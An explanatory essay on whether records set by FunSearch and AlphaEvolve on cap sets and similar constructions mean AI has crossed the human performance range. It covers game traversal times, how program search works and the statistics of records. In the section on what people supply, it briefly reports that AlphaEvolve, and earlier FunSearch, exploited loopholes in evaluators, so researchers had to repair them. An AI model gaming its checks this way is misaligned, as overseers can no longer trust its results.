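# Whether AI records in mathematical constructions and algorithms count as crossing the human range

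## The human range and what it takes to cross it

Since 2023, AI systems have set records on open problems in mathematics where the task is to build the best object, such as the largest set of points that avoids a given pattern or the scheme for multiplying two matrices that uses the fewest scalar multiplications. The best known of these systems are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind. AI forecasters have separately been measuring how long machines take to get from the level of a human beginner at a task to the level of the best human. Whether each mathematical record means that AI has passed the best human at another task depends on what passing the best human involves, which people have worked out most fully for board games.

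Go ranks run from about 30 kyu, for someone who has just learned the rules, down to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 to 7 amateur dan. Nine professional dan grades follow. A game between amateurs is about even if the weaker player gets roughly one free move at the start for each rank of difference. Professional grades are much closer together, perhaps a quarter to a third of a free move apart. Federations also use game results to calculate Elo-type ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. On the European scale, a 20-kyu player is rated near 100, a first-dan amateur near 2100 and a top professional near 2940.

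The scores of all the players on that scale form a skill distribution, the spread of many people's scores on one task. The human range is the part of the scale from the beginner to the best human. An AI makes a crossing when it moves through that range, from a date of entry at the bottom to a date of exit at the top. The traversal time is the time between the two dates.

### Dating a crossing

Most of the published crossing dates come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI progress might unfold. Its index of these dates, *Range of human performance*, lists chess, Go, English draughts, the video game StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease.

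Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go. The first Go program dates from 1968, but Grace does not know how well it played. She relies on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and by a Go wiki, which put programs above human beginners by 1987. Because early programs did not play in human tournaments and so had no ratings, she can give only a latest possible date for when AI entered the human range.

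The exit date is much firmer. In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games do not settle who is stronger in general, so Grace adds a step. In October 2017 DeepMind presented a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. On an Elo-type scale, odds multiply along a chain of players. The new version's odds against the May version were 89 to 11, so it would be at least Ke Jie's equal if the May version's odds against him were 11 to 89 or better. That means the May version needed to win only 11% of its games against Ke Jie, and it had already beaten him in a match.

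In draughts, the dates when AI entered and left the human range are both uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates that the crossing took about 38 years, from 1956 to 1994. In 1956 Arthur Samuel demonstrated his draughts program on television. Part of the evidence that it played at beginner level is that IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points after the company showed the program to its shareholders, which AI Impacts rightly calls weak evidence. The latest entry date AI Impacts allows is 1961, which would still make the crossing 33 years long. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title without ever having won a match against him. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team also showed that performance in draughts has a ceiling,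 by working out how either side can force a draw from the starting position.

Chess has the best scale of these examples. Elo ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest any human has reached. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates AI's entry into this range to 1957, when a program was at about 800 according to a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec (the study could not find his source). It dates the exit to 2006, 49 years later, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating at that time. Most people would date the exit to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but a match win does not establish a higher rating. Using 1997 would give a traversal time of 40 years, so the choice of criterion changes the result by nine years even in the game with the cleanest data.

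The StarCraft estimate is based on less evidence. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that the crossing took about 21 years. The date AI entered the range, 1998, comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The date it left is based on DeepMind's AlphaStar beating one strong professional 5–0 in 2018. He seems to have finished thirteenth in that year's standings, so the win supports "high professional level" and not much more, and even this depends on how fast the program is allowed to issue commands.

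All of these studies rely on the same four things. The first is a common scale for scoring people and machines. The second is a set of people placed along that scale, who mark its bottom and top and give some idea of what lies between. The third and fourth are the dates when AI entered the range and when it left. In chess, the scale is separate from the people, since a rating can be stated without naming an opponent. In draughts and StarCraft, the people more or less are the scale, and a program's level depends only on whom it has beaten.

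Any of the four can be missing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent research project, began with a prompt from AI Impacts to find out how long machines took to go from the worst human performance to the average, and from the average to superhuman. It turned to other questions mostly for practical reasons, including that people had tested programs for some tasks only against experts. If nobody compared a program with beginners, it may have a date of exit, but its date of entry is unknown.

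### Why forecasters want the traversal time

The traversal time matters to forecasters because it is roughly how much warning people would get. If AI took days rather than decades to go from mediocre to best at the things that matter, a machine that looks unimpressive could surpass everyone almost at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that the human range is narrow in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He calls the distance from "village idiot" to Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs", since both have the same parts and a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. Scott Alexander describes what this could mean for AI in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), where he suggests that AI might reach the level of an average person on January 1st, 2040 and Einstein's on January 2nd.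 AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues instead that the range is wide compared with the space below it. Its main evidence is how slowly AI crossed the human range in board games, but it also cites large differences in ability among people. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

The two sides disagree partly because Yudkowsky measures the distance between brain designs, while AI Impacts measures the distance between performances. A forecaster needs to know how much work it takes to build a machine at each level, and AI Impacts concedes that variation among people is a poor guide to this. Its reason is that harmful mutations turn up in every generation, and breaking a random piece of a machine usually makes it worse, however hard the machine was to design or is to improve. So people could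 differ a great deal in performance under either theory. The traversal times are better evidence, since they at least measure how long the engineering took.

These past crossings are still not great evidence about AI in general. AI Impacts notes that most of its cases are board games, and that past crossings are a weaker guide to the future if progress starts to come from a different source, such as AI that improves itself. One short crossing did not involve a game. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) found that programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a test of recognizing what a picture shows. Alexander also wondered why machines land inside the human range so often, when they are usually far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A reader of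 Slate Star Codex replied that this may be a selection effect, because people only hold contests that both sides have some chance of winning. That seems right to me, and it would make long crossings look more typical than they are.

Recent general-purpose models have moved through the human range faster than the game programs did. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed groups of people on a scale that Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers had built for comparing AI models. It estimates that the leading models passed the average human on technical and scientific tests in December 2022 and PhD-level specialists in May 2025, 29 months later. A projection from the same data, in which GPT-5 was the strongest model, has models passing elite performers in October 2027. These dates are rough because most of the human groups were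 placed using only two to four scores each. Even so, a few years is much shorter than the half-century that chess took, and much longer than Yudkowsky's picture suggests if it is read as a matter of days.

### Problems with a best value and no players

Many open problems in mathematics have a best value reached so far, but nothing like a rating list. The cap set problem is a good example, and its smallest interesting case is small enough to write out by hand.

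A cap set is a set of points in *n* dimensions, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three distinct points lie on a line. Three points lie on a line when their total in each coordinate is a multiple of 3. In two dimensions, the nine possible points form a three-by-three grid. The rows, the columns and the two main diagonals are lines, and so are some triples that wrap around the edge of the grid, such as (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0). The problem is to choose as many points as possible without completing a line.

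The four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Their coordinates are all 0 or 1, so three of them could sum to zero only if they matched in both coordinates, which would make them the same point. This set is a construction, an explicit object whose existence proves a bound. It shows that a cap set can reach size four, which makes four a lower bound on the largest possible size.

Proving that nobody can do better takes a different kind of argument. Suppose someone had a cap set of five points. No row can hold three of them, so the three rows must hold two, two and one. Call the point alone in its row *p*. Four lines pass through *p*. One is its row, which has no other chosen point, so the other four points lie on the remaining three lines. Two of those points must then share a line, and together with *p* they fill it, which a cap set doesn't allow. Four is therefore an upper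 bound, a value that no construction can exceed. It matches the lower bound, so the largest possible cap set here has exactly four points.

Checking a construction is much easier than finding one. An evaluator is a program that checks a candidate and gives it a score. Here, it takes a list of points, looks for a forbidden triple, and returns the size of the set if it finds none. Given the four points above, it returns 4. If someone adds (2,2), it finds that (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) form a line and rejects the set. The FunSearch paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), describes problems of this sort as easy to evaluate but typically hard to solve. The difference in difficulty grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, the largest cap set has 112 points. An evaluator can verify it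 by checking, for each of its 6,216 pairs of points, whether the one point that would complete their line is also in the set. Six is the highest dimension for which mathematicians know the exact maximum. For eight dimensions, Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space, the set of candidates that a search could consider, at around 3 to the power 1,600.

Where the upper and lower bounds do not meet, mathematicians keep a record of the best value known at a given date, whoever or whatever found it. They keep one for each dimension and another for the growth constant, the number *c* such that the largest cap sets in *n* dimensions grow roughly as *c* to the power *n*. Any single cap set gives a lower bound on *c*, because pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another produces a cap set in the combined dimensions. The four points in two dimensions give 16 in four dimensions,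 64 in six and so on, so *c* is at least 2. The 112 points in six dimensions raise this bound to the sixth root of 112, about 2.195. Cleverer ways of combining small sets give higher bounds. FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2202 in 2023, and *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) gives the record as of November 2026, 2.2292. The true value could be anywhere above that, up to the upper bound of about 2.7551, which Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved with an algebraic method.

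A record on this scale can also be worth almost nothing. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) proved that for any cap set there is another, in some higher dimension, with a slightly better growth rate. Applying the method to the record at the time, 2.2203, produced an improvement in the 452nd decimal place. Nobody would call that the same kind of achievement as FunSearch's, yet an evaluator that only checks whether the new number is larger would pass both.

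Rybka's chess rating of 2902 was meaningful because many people had ratings below it, from club beginners to Kasparov. A cap set record has only a short list of earlier records below it. Which of the four things does a record supply: the common scale, the people placed along it, the date of entry or the date of exit?

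## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve find a construction

Rybka's rating belonged to one program that played its own games, whereas the records of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve come from a language model, other software and people working together. The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, writes short pieces of code. Ordinary software runs the code, scores the results, and picks which pieces go back to the model. People set up the process and sometimes intervene partway through. What a record's date means depends partly on what the machine did to produce the record.

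### What FunSearch starts from

To use FunSearch, a person writes a Python specification containing an evaluator and a first version of the program to improve. That is enough in principle, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues got much better results when they also wrote a skeleton, the part of the program that stays fixed, and left a single function for the model to rewrite. This approach is called program search because FunSearch looks for code that builds a good object rather than editing the object itself.

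For cap sets, the skeleton is a greedy algorithm. It uses a priority function to give every point in *n* dimensions a number. Then it goes through the points from the highest number to the lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set. The evaluator then counts the points in the set. Only the priority function can change, and its first version returns 0 for every point.

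The builder computes all the priorities before it adds anything, so they cannot depend on what is already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found it surprising that such simple programs do well, and got no improvement from programs that took the growing set into account. The skeleton can still produce any of the largest cap sets, because a function that returns 1 on the set's points and 0 elsewhere would make the builder reproduce it. The difficulty is finding a function that produces such a set without being given a list of its points.

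### A cap set built by hand

In three dimensions, for example, there are 27 points. The starting function gives all of them 0, so every choice is a tie, and the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order (000, 001, 002, 010 and so on, where 012 is short for the point (0,1,2)). The builder takes 000 and 001, then skips 002 because it would complete a line with them. It then takes 010 and 011, and these four points rule out everything else that begins with 0. Among the points that begin with 1, it likewise takes only 100, 101, 110 and 111. It can't add any point that begins with 2, so it stops with eight points. For example, 200 would complete a line with 000 and 100, and 222 would complete one with 000 and 111.

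Now suppose the model rewrites the function so that it returns 1 when a point's last coordinate equals the number of nonzero entries among its first two, and 0 otherwise. Nine points get a 1: 000, 011, 021, 101, 112, 122, 201, 212 and 222. The builder tries these first and can take all nine because no three lie on a line.

Along any line, each coordinate either keeps the same value at all three points or takes the values 0, 1 and 2 once each. A coordinate that varies is nonzero at two of the points, and one that stays the same is nonzero at none or all three. So if at least one of the first two coordinates varies, those two coordinates have 2, 4 or 5 nonzero entries in total across the three points. For these nine points, that total is also the sum of the last coordinates, which must be a multiple of 3 on a line, so the three points can't form a line. If neither of the first two coordinates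 varies, the last one, which depends only on those two, doesn't vary either, so all three points are the same.

Every other point is now blocked (001, for instance, would complete a line with 101 and 201), and the evaluator returns 9, the maximum in three dimensions, instead of 8. The change takes one line of code, which doesn't list any points.

### The loop

FunSearch makes changes of this kind over and over. In each round, it takes two earlier priority functions from a database of programs and puts them into a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The lower-scoring function comes first, named priority_v0, and the better one comes second, named priority_v1. FunSearch then adds the opening line of a function named priority_v2 and leaves the rest blank. A model trained on code will tend to fill the blank with something that looks like the next step in the series. Romera-Paredes and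 colleagues found that prompts with two earlier functions worked better than prompts with one, and that adding more brought little further improvement.

The model was Codey, which Google built for writing code. The team chose it over a better but slower model and did not train it further for these problems. It wrote four candidate programs for each prompt. The team thinks Codey made little use of the mathematics, and describes it as a source of varied, working programs with "occasionally interesting ideas".

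The evaluator runs every candidate program. For the cap set problem, each program had 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory. FunSearch discards any program that crashes, exceeds these limits or produces an invalid set, and stores the others with their scores. Language models often write plausible but incorrect code, and this step keeps such code from producing false results.

FunSearch strongly favours the best programs when choosing which to include in the next prompt. It groups programs with identical scores on every test and picks a group with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score and *T* is a setting that starts at 0.1, falls as programs accumulate, and then resets. Taken at face value, this formula makes a group at least e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely to be picked than a group scoring one point lower. Within a group, shorter programs are more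 likely to be picked.

A search this greedy can easily get stuck on a decent program that no small change improves. FunSearch therefore keeps ten separate populations of programs, called islands, and never mixes programs from different islands in one prompt. Every four hours it clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island.

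In eight dimensions, this process produced a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. It did so in only 4 of 140 runs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say their results took around a million samples (programs written by the model). That figure is probably for one experiment, since another took about two million on its own. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) stresses that the model did not write the winning function straight away. The function came at the end of a long series of proposals, each based on programs that had survived earlier rounds.

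### Why search for programs

The same sort of trial and error could work on the points directly, by adding or removing a few at a time and keeping whatever scores better. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares this direct search with program search. Calling a language model takes far more computation than moving a point, so program search often tries thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. But short programs tend to produce regular objects, and many of the best objects in this part of mathematics are regular. Several programs may also produce the same good object, while the many irregular sets on which a direct search gets stuck may not correspond to any short program.

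The program is much shorter than the object it helps build. The biggest object from FunSearch's cap set work is a list of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each, or about 5.7 million digits. The priority function used to build it has fewer than twenty lines. Changing one of those lines can rearrange thousands of vectors at once, while a search that edits the list entry by entry would take a very long time to make the same change.

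People can also read a program. The code for the 512-point set checks whether certain pairs of coordinates in mirrored positions are equal. The team used that clue to describe the whole set as four groups of 128 points. One group contains exactly half of the points that have no zero coordinate. They noticed that the best cap set in six dimensions, which has 112 points, has a very similar structure, which would have been much harder to spot from a bare list of 512 points.

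### From a short list to every high dimension

The greedy builder has to rank 3ⁿ points, which limits it to a modest number of dimensions. Better lower bounds on the growth constant come from cap sets in hundreds of dimensions, where there are too many points to list. To build these sets, FunSearch searched for instructions for combining small cap sets into a huge one.

Tyrrell's *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022) describes the method, which builds on earlier work by Yves Edel. It starts with three cap sets in six dimensions. A₀ has 12 points, and A₁ and A₂ have 112 each. No two points of A₀ sum to zero with a point of A₁ or A₂, and no three points taken one from each set sum to zero.

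A string of 0s, 1s and 2s can describe how to combine the sets A₀, A₁ and A₂. The string 021 means joining every point of A₀ to every point of A₂ and every point of A₁, in that order, which gives a cap set in 18 dimensions. Other three-digit strings give other cap sets in the same 18 dimensions, and the aim is to merge as many of them as possible without creating a line.

An admissible set is a list of recipes for which merging is safe. In the version that FunSearch used, it has to meet these conditions:

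- Every recipe has the same number *w* of nonzero entries, and no two recipes have them in the same positions.
- For any three recipes, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, in some order.

If three points come from three different recipes, the second condition guarantees a position where A₀, A₁ and A₂ prevent them from summing to zero, so they cannot form a line. If two come from one recipe and the third from another, the first condition also rules out a line, because it guarantees a position where the shared recipe has a 0 and the other does not.

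There are at most (*m* choose *w*) recipes of length *m*, one for each way to place the nonzero entries. Tyrrell writes I(*m*,*w*) for an admissible set that reaches this maximum. The merged cap set then has (*m* choose *w*) × |A₀|^(*m*−*w*) × |A₁|^*w* points, where the bars stand for the number of points in a set.

FunSearch found an I(15,10), which contains 3,003 recipes. Tyrrell's method can first combine the six-dimensional sets into 30-dimensional blocks, so that recipes of length 15 give a cap set in 450 dimensions. A block of 5 × 12 × 112⁴ points replaces A₀, and blocks of 112⁵ points replace A₁ and A₂. The formula then gives a cap set with more than 10¹⁵⁵ points. The 450th root of its size is 2.2195, the bound that Romera-Paredes and colleagues report for this admissible set.

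Pairing copies of this cap set, as with the smaller ones, extends the bound to every high dimension. When the number of dimensions is not a multiple of 450, the leftover coordinates can all be 0. The 100 coordinates left over in 1,000 dimensions lower the growth rate to about 2.05, but 100 left over in 100,000 dimensions have little effect, and the rate is 2.218.

FunSearch needed human help to get to the I(15,10). Its first full-size find was an I(12,7) with 792 recipes, which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The team read the code and saw that it used only the remainder of a position's number after division by 4, so it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three. They ran FunSearch again with a score that also rewarded functions whose top-ranked recipes nearly all made it into the set, which made the pattern easier to see. Then they checked that rotating the entries within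 any of the four groups left the admissible set unchanged.

The researchers rewrote the skeleton to consider only sets with this symmetry. Each group of three positions then has just seven usable patterns, so for recipes of length 24 the builder ranks at most 7⁸ candidates (fewer than 6 million) instead of 3²⁴ (about 282 billion). In this smaller search space, FunSearch found I(15,10) and then the list of 237,984 recipes. That list is only about two-thirds of the maximum size for recipes of this length, but it still gives the bound of 2.2202.

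These records were much easier for FunSearch than the 512-point set. All 15 of its runs on admissible sets beat the previous bound. Three of five runs found a full I(12,7), and two of five found the I(15,10). The I(15,10) took about two million programs, and the team estimates that repeating such an experiment would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400. They also tried the I(15,10) with parts of FunSearch removed, running each version five times. No run succeeded without the skeleton, without evolution (so that every prompt was the original one) or with a single island. One run succeeded with one earlier program in the prompt instead of two. Five runs per version are too few to rank the parts, but the average scores also fell a long way without the skeleton or without evolution.

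The I(12,7) runs also support the idea that program search favors regular objects. Fewer than 1% of full I(12,7) sets have the rotation symmetry, yet all three successful runs produced a set with this symmetry.

Tyrrell conjectured that full-size admissible sets exist for every length and every number of nonzero entries. Pebody (2024) disproved this in *Admissible sets do not exist for all parameters*, and also proved that only finitely many exist outside a few simple families. Incomplete lists, like the one behind the 2.2202 bound, can still be used.

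### What AlphaEvolve changed

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a successor that keeps FunSearch's loop and enlarges almost every part of it. Their own comparison of the two systems comes to this:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language of the code | Python | any |
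| Models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | leading models, with a benefit from better ones |
| Prompt | earlier programs only | also instructions, background and feedback |
| Time to test one candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors at once |
| Scores | one | several at the same time |
| Samples needed | millions | thousands |

The user marks the parts of a file that may change. The model answers with a set of edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement, so one answer can alter several distant parts of a long program. For matrix multiplication, the team started from a standard numerical method that adjusts a scheme step by step to reduce its error. In one example, a chain of 15 rewrites changed how the method chose its starting values, took its steps and measured error. The additions included a penalty for numbers that were not multiples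 of one half, which helps because the evaluator rounds the numbers before checking that the scheme is exact.

AlphaEvolve used two Google models. The faster one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced most of the suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced a better one. The benefit of the stronger model seems to depend on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues beat the best published bound on one fairly simple problem with a cheap model for a few dollars, but on a harder problem the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

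A new program is tested first on small, easy cases, and on harder ones only if it does well enough. This saves a lot of computing, since a full test of one program can take around 100 hours of processor time, spread over many machines.

The most important change for mathematical records may be that AlphaEvolve, for most of its mathematical problems, evolves programs that search for a construction, whereas a FunSearch program describes how to build one. Each AlphaEvolve search program starts from the best construction so far, runs for a limited time, such as 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the best construction it finds. The programs that score best early in a run are good at making large improvements to random constructions, while later ones are better at refining nearly optimal ones. The final record often comes from a chain of these programs.

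The drop from millions of samples to thousands is less dramatic than it looks, because these figures count only the programs written by the model. Georgiev and colleagues point out that one such program can search through millions of candidate constructions on its own. AlphaEvolve may well examine more constructions than FunSearch did, since the programs now do much of the searching that used to happen in the loop.

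It also makes the programs harder to learn from, because a chain of search programs contains no single rule for the object. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a rule, they used "generalizer mode", which scores a program on many sizes of the problem and so rewards patterns that hold for all of them. For one problem about sets containing a line in every direction, this produced a general construction. Google's Deep Think then proved that the construction works, and AlphaProof, another Google system, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check.

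### Who supplies what

Novikov and colleagues sum up the division of labor by saying that the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". People in fact supply a fair amount of the how as well. Their share is:

- The problem. Most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries came from the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to state them.
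- The evaluator, preferably one that gives partial credit. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of the touching ones. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, had Gemini models draft some of this code, so people no longer write all of it by hand.
- Repairs to the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in their checks, and in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) Alexander Novikov recalls similar behavior from FunSearch. Bérczi ran about ten experiments on each of three problems, partly to close such gaps between runs. A typical run lasted 15 to 24 hours and went through more than 5,000 candidates.
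- The formulation, which includes the skeleton, the kind of program to evolve and any restriction such as symmetry. Setting up a problem took Georgiev and colleagues up to a few hours on average. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, offer a version of FunSearch in which a new problem requires only a small change to the Python code and a choice of model.
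- Hints. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to remove as many points as possible from a grid of *q*² points while keeping a certain property. At first it removed a number on the order of *q* log *q*. When Georgiev and colleagues told it that removing about *q*^1.5 was possible, without telling it how, it found ways to do so. They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better in the hands of an expert on the problem.
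- A reading of the results, as with the symmetry in the I(12,7), and the decision about what to try next.

The system's share is:

- New versions of the code, in the thousands or millions, without anyone having to specify which kinds of change to try.
- The running, checking and scoring of every version.
- The choice of which programs to keep and build on.
- With AlphaEvolve, the search methods themselves, and a sequence of them suited to different stages of the problem.
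- The construction, and sometimes a program short enough for people to learn something from it.

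## What a record says about the people who held it

A mathematical record is like a chess rating list with only the top line left. It doesn't show who else tried, how well they did, or how many there were. Basic statistics shows how little we can learn about a group from its top score, and the history of the cap set bounds shows what the top scores depended on in practice.

### The best of many tries

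A record tends to rise as more people try a problem, even if nobody gets better at it. Suppose that people each try a problem once, independently, and that their scores follow a normal distribution, in which about two-thirds of scores fall within one standard deviation of the average. With 10 people, the expected best score is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. With 100 people it is 2.5, with 1,000 it is 3.2, and with 10,000 it is 3.9.

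Very different groups can therefore produce the same record. Each of these would reach about 100 points on average:

- 10 people with an average of 61.5 and a standard deviation of 25
- 10,000 people with an average of 61.5 and a standard deviation of 10
- 10 people with an average of 84.6 and a standard deviation of 10

An AI that scored 90 would fall short of the record in all three groups. But it would outscore about 87% of people like those in the first group, 99.8% in the second and 70% in the third.

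However much we know about a record, we can't infer the distribution of skill from it without knowing how many people tried for it. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people who would score *x* or less. The chance that all *N* people score *x* or less is *F*(*x*) to the power *N*. Suppose we could rerun history many times and learn exactly how often the record ends up at or below each value. For any guess at *N*, we could take the *N*th root of those frequencies and get a distribution of skill that fits the data perfectly. If the record stays at or below 100 in half of the reruns, then a score of 100 beats 93.3% of people if *N* is 10, and 99.993% if *N* is 10,000. We learn much less from a real record, because history runs only once.

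The same model gives the odds that a newcomer will take the record. If all tries are independent and come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, each is equally likely to be the best. So if people have made *N* tries and a newcomer makes *n* more, the newcomer takes the record with probability *n*/(*N*+*n*). A machine that made a million tries against a thousand human ones would take the record 999 times out of 1,000 without being any better per try. Even if its tries averaged one standard deviation below the human ones, its best would still be around 3.9 standard deviations above the human average, compared with 3.2 for the best human try.

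Real attempts are not independent, though, because people read each other's papers. Suppose half the variance in scores comes from something everyone shares, such as the best published method. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so it adds nothing to the gap between the best person and the average one. The expected gap for 10,000 people shrinks from 3.9 to 2.7 standard deviations, about what 200 independent people would reach. The more people share, the more the record depends on the quality of the method rather than on individual skill.

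Computers make *N* even harder to interpret, because one person can start as many tries as the budget allows. FunSearch found its 512-point cap set in 4 of 140 runs, so ten runs would have had only about a one in four chance of finding it. The number of FunSearch runs is public, but nobody counted the human attempts, and someone who found a cap set smaller than the record would have had little reason to publish it.

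### From 496 to 512 points

The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points before FunSearch found one with 512. Pairing the 112-point set in six dimensions with the four-point set in two dimensions gives only 448, so finding the 496-point set had already required a cleverer method than pairing.

It is hard to tell whether 496 was a strong human result. Eight-dimensional space splits into nine parallel copies of six-dimensional space, and each copy can hold at most 112 points of a cap set, so a cap set in eight dimensions has at most 1,008 points. This simple bound leaves room for hundreds more points than 496. The old record could have been the best that many capable people could do over decades, or it could have stood because few people had put much computing into eight dimensions.

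FunSearch's best-known cap set, with 512 points, was the largest known in eight dimensions, but at first it did not improve the lower bound on the growth constant. The eighth root of 512 is about 2.181, less than the 2.1955 given by a 112-point set in six dimensions from the 1970s. The new set became useful for the growth constant only three years later, as part of someone else's construction.

### The growth constant before FunSearch

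The editorial introduction to Tyrrell's paper describes the first improvements on the starting bound of 2. In 1970 Giuseppe Pellegrino found 20 points in four dimensions, which raised the bound to about 2.115. Soon afterwards several mathematicians used design theory, the study of very regular arrangements of finite sets, to construct the 112-point set. That raised the bound to 2.1955.

To improve the bound further, people had to stop multiplying a single set by itself. Robert Calderbank and Peter Fishburn reached 2.2101 in 1994. In 2004, Yves Edel built on their work to create a method of merging many products according to a recipe, which gave a bound of 2.2174.

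The gain is easiest to see in 480 dimensions. The plain product of eighty 112-point sets has 112⁸⁰ points. The recipes here have ten positions, five of them nonzero, with one recipe for each of the 252 ways to choose those five. Each recipe produces a set smaller than the plain product, because the blocks at its five zero positions are only 96/112 of the full size, but together the 252 sets contain about 117 times as many points as the plain product. Spread over 480 dimensions, this gain raises the growth rate only from 2.1955 to 2.2174.

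The bound then did not change for 18 years. In 2022 Tyrrell raised it to 2.2180 by finding a better list of recipes, each with eleven positions and seven nonzero entries. The list has one recipe for each of the 330 ways to place the nonzero entries, and each entry can be 1 or 2, which makes 2,310 two-way choices. Every three recipes on the list must also pass a test, and there are nearly six million such triples. Nobody would attempt this by hand. Tyrrell used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a set of yes-or-no choices that satisfies every condition. A full list of this kind gives a bound just under 2.218 with Edel's method, and Tyrrell's extension of the method raised it to just above 2.218. Kovács (2026), in *A superlinear improvement on line-free sets in 𝔽ₚ³*, likewise credits the improvement to both the extension and the solver.

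So the record that FunSearch beat already belonged to a person working with a computer, and the computer had done the searching.

### Where the mathematicians' effort went

The 18-year gap could mean that 2.2174 was very hard to beat, or that few people tried. There is some reason to suspect the second, because the upper bound was the more famous half of the problem. Roy Meshulam proved in 1995 that a cap set has at most about 3ⁿ/*n* points, and according to *Past and Future of the Cap Set Problem* (Croot, Lev and Pach, 2024), mathematicians considered it a major challenge to improve significantly on that bound. Michael Bateman and Nets Katz later improved it slightly, but this still left the upper bound on the growth constant at 3.

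Ellenberg and Gijswijt then lowered it to about 2.755 by adapting a method that Croot, Lev and Pach had invented for a related problem. Terence Tao's short version of the argument takes three points *x*, *y* and *z*, computes 1 − (*xᵢ* + *yᵢ* + *zᵢ*)² for each coordinate *i*, and multiplies the results modulo 3. Each factor is 1 if the three coordinates sum to zero and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore 1 only when the three points sum to zero, which in a cap set happens only when all three are the same point.

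The product can be viewed as a three-dimensional table, with one entry for every choice of *x*, *y* and *z* from the cap set. The entries are 1 along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Tao proved that building such a table takes at least as many simple pieces as the cap set has points, where a simple piece is a function of one of the points times a function of the other two. Multiplying out the formula gives only terms of degree 2*n* or less, so in every term at least one of the three points contributes degree 2*n*/3 or less. Grouping the terms by that point's contribution gives at most three times as many pieces as there are possible low-degree contributions, a number that grows roughly as 2.755ⁿ. The cap set can't have more points than there are pieces.

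This one idea lowered the upper bound by about 0.245, more than the lower bound has risen since 1970. An evaluator like FunSearch's could not have scored partial progress toward it, because half of such a proof gives no bound. A list of lower-bound records therefore leaves out some of the best human work on the problem.

### AI searches for better recipes

On its way to the bound of 2.2202, FunSearch searched for better recipes for Edel and Tyrrell's construction. Its first full list involved 5,544 two-way choices, compared with Tyrrell's 2,310. FunSearch had outperformed a mathematician using a SAT solver, but on the part of the work the solver had done. That is a real achievement, but it is little evidence of how FunSearch compares with a mathematician working alone.

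Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, continued in the same direction with recipes of length 27 and reached a bound of 2.2203. The language model writes a program with several options for some of its parts, and an ordinary search algorithm tries combinations of those options. The program that produced their best list had about 10¹⁵ possible versions, so a single call to the model gave the search algorithm many versions to explore.

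The X-evolve searches depended heavily on FunSearch's. Zhai and colleagues gave the model a hint that steered it towards symmetry, which FunSearch's team had already exploited, and towards relations between neighboring entries. They report that the hint helped a lot. They also took the greedy builder and the form of the problem from FunSearch. It therefore makes little sense to treat the two results as independent samples of AI ability.

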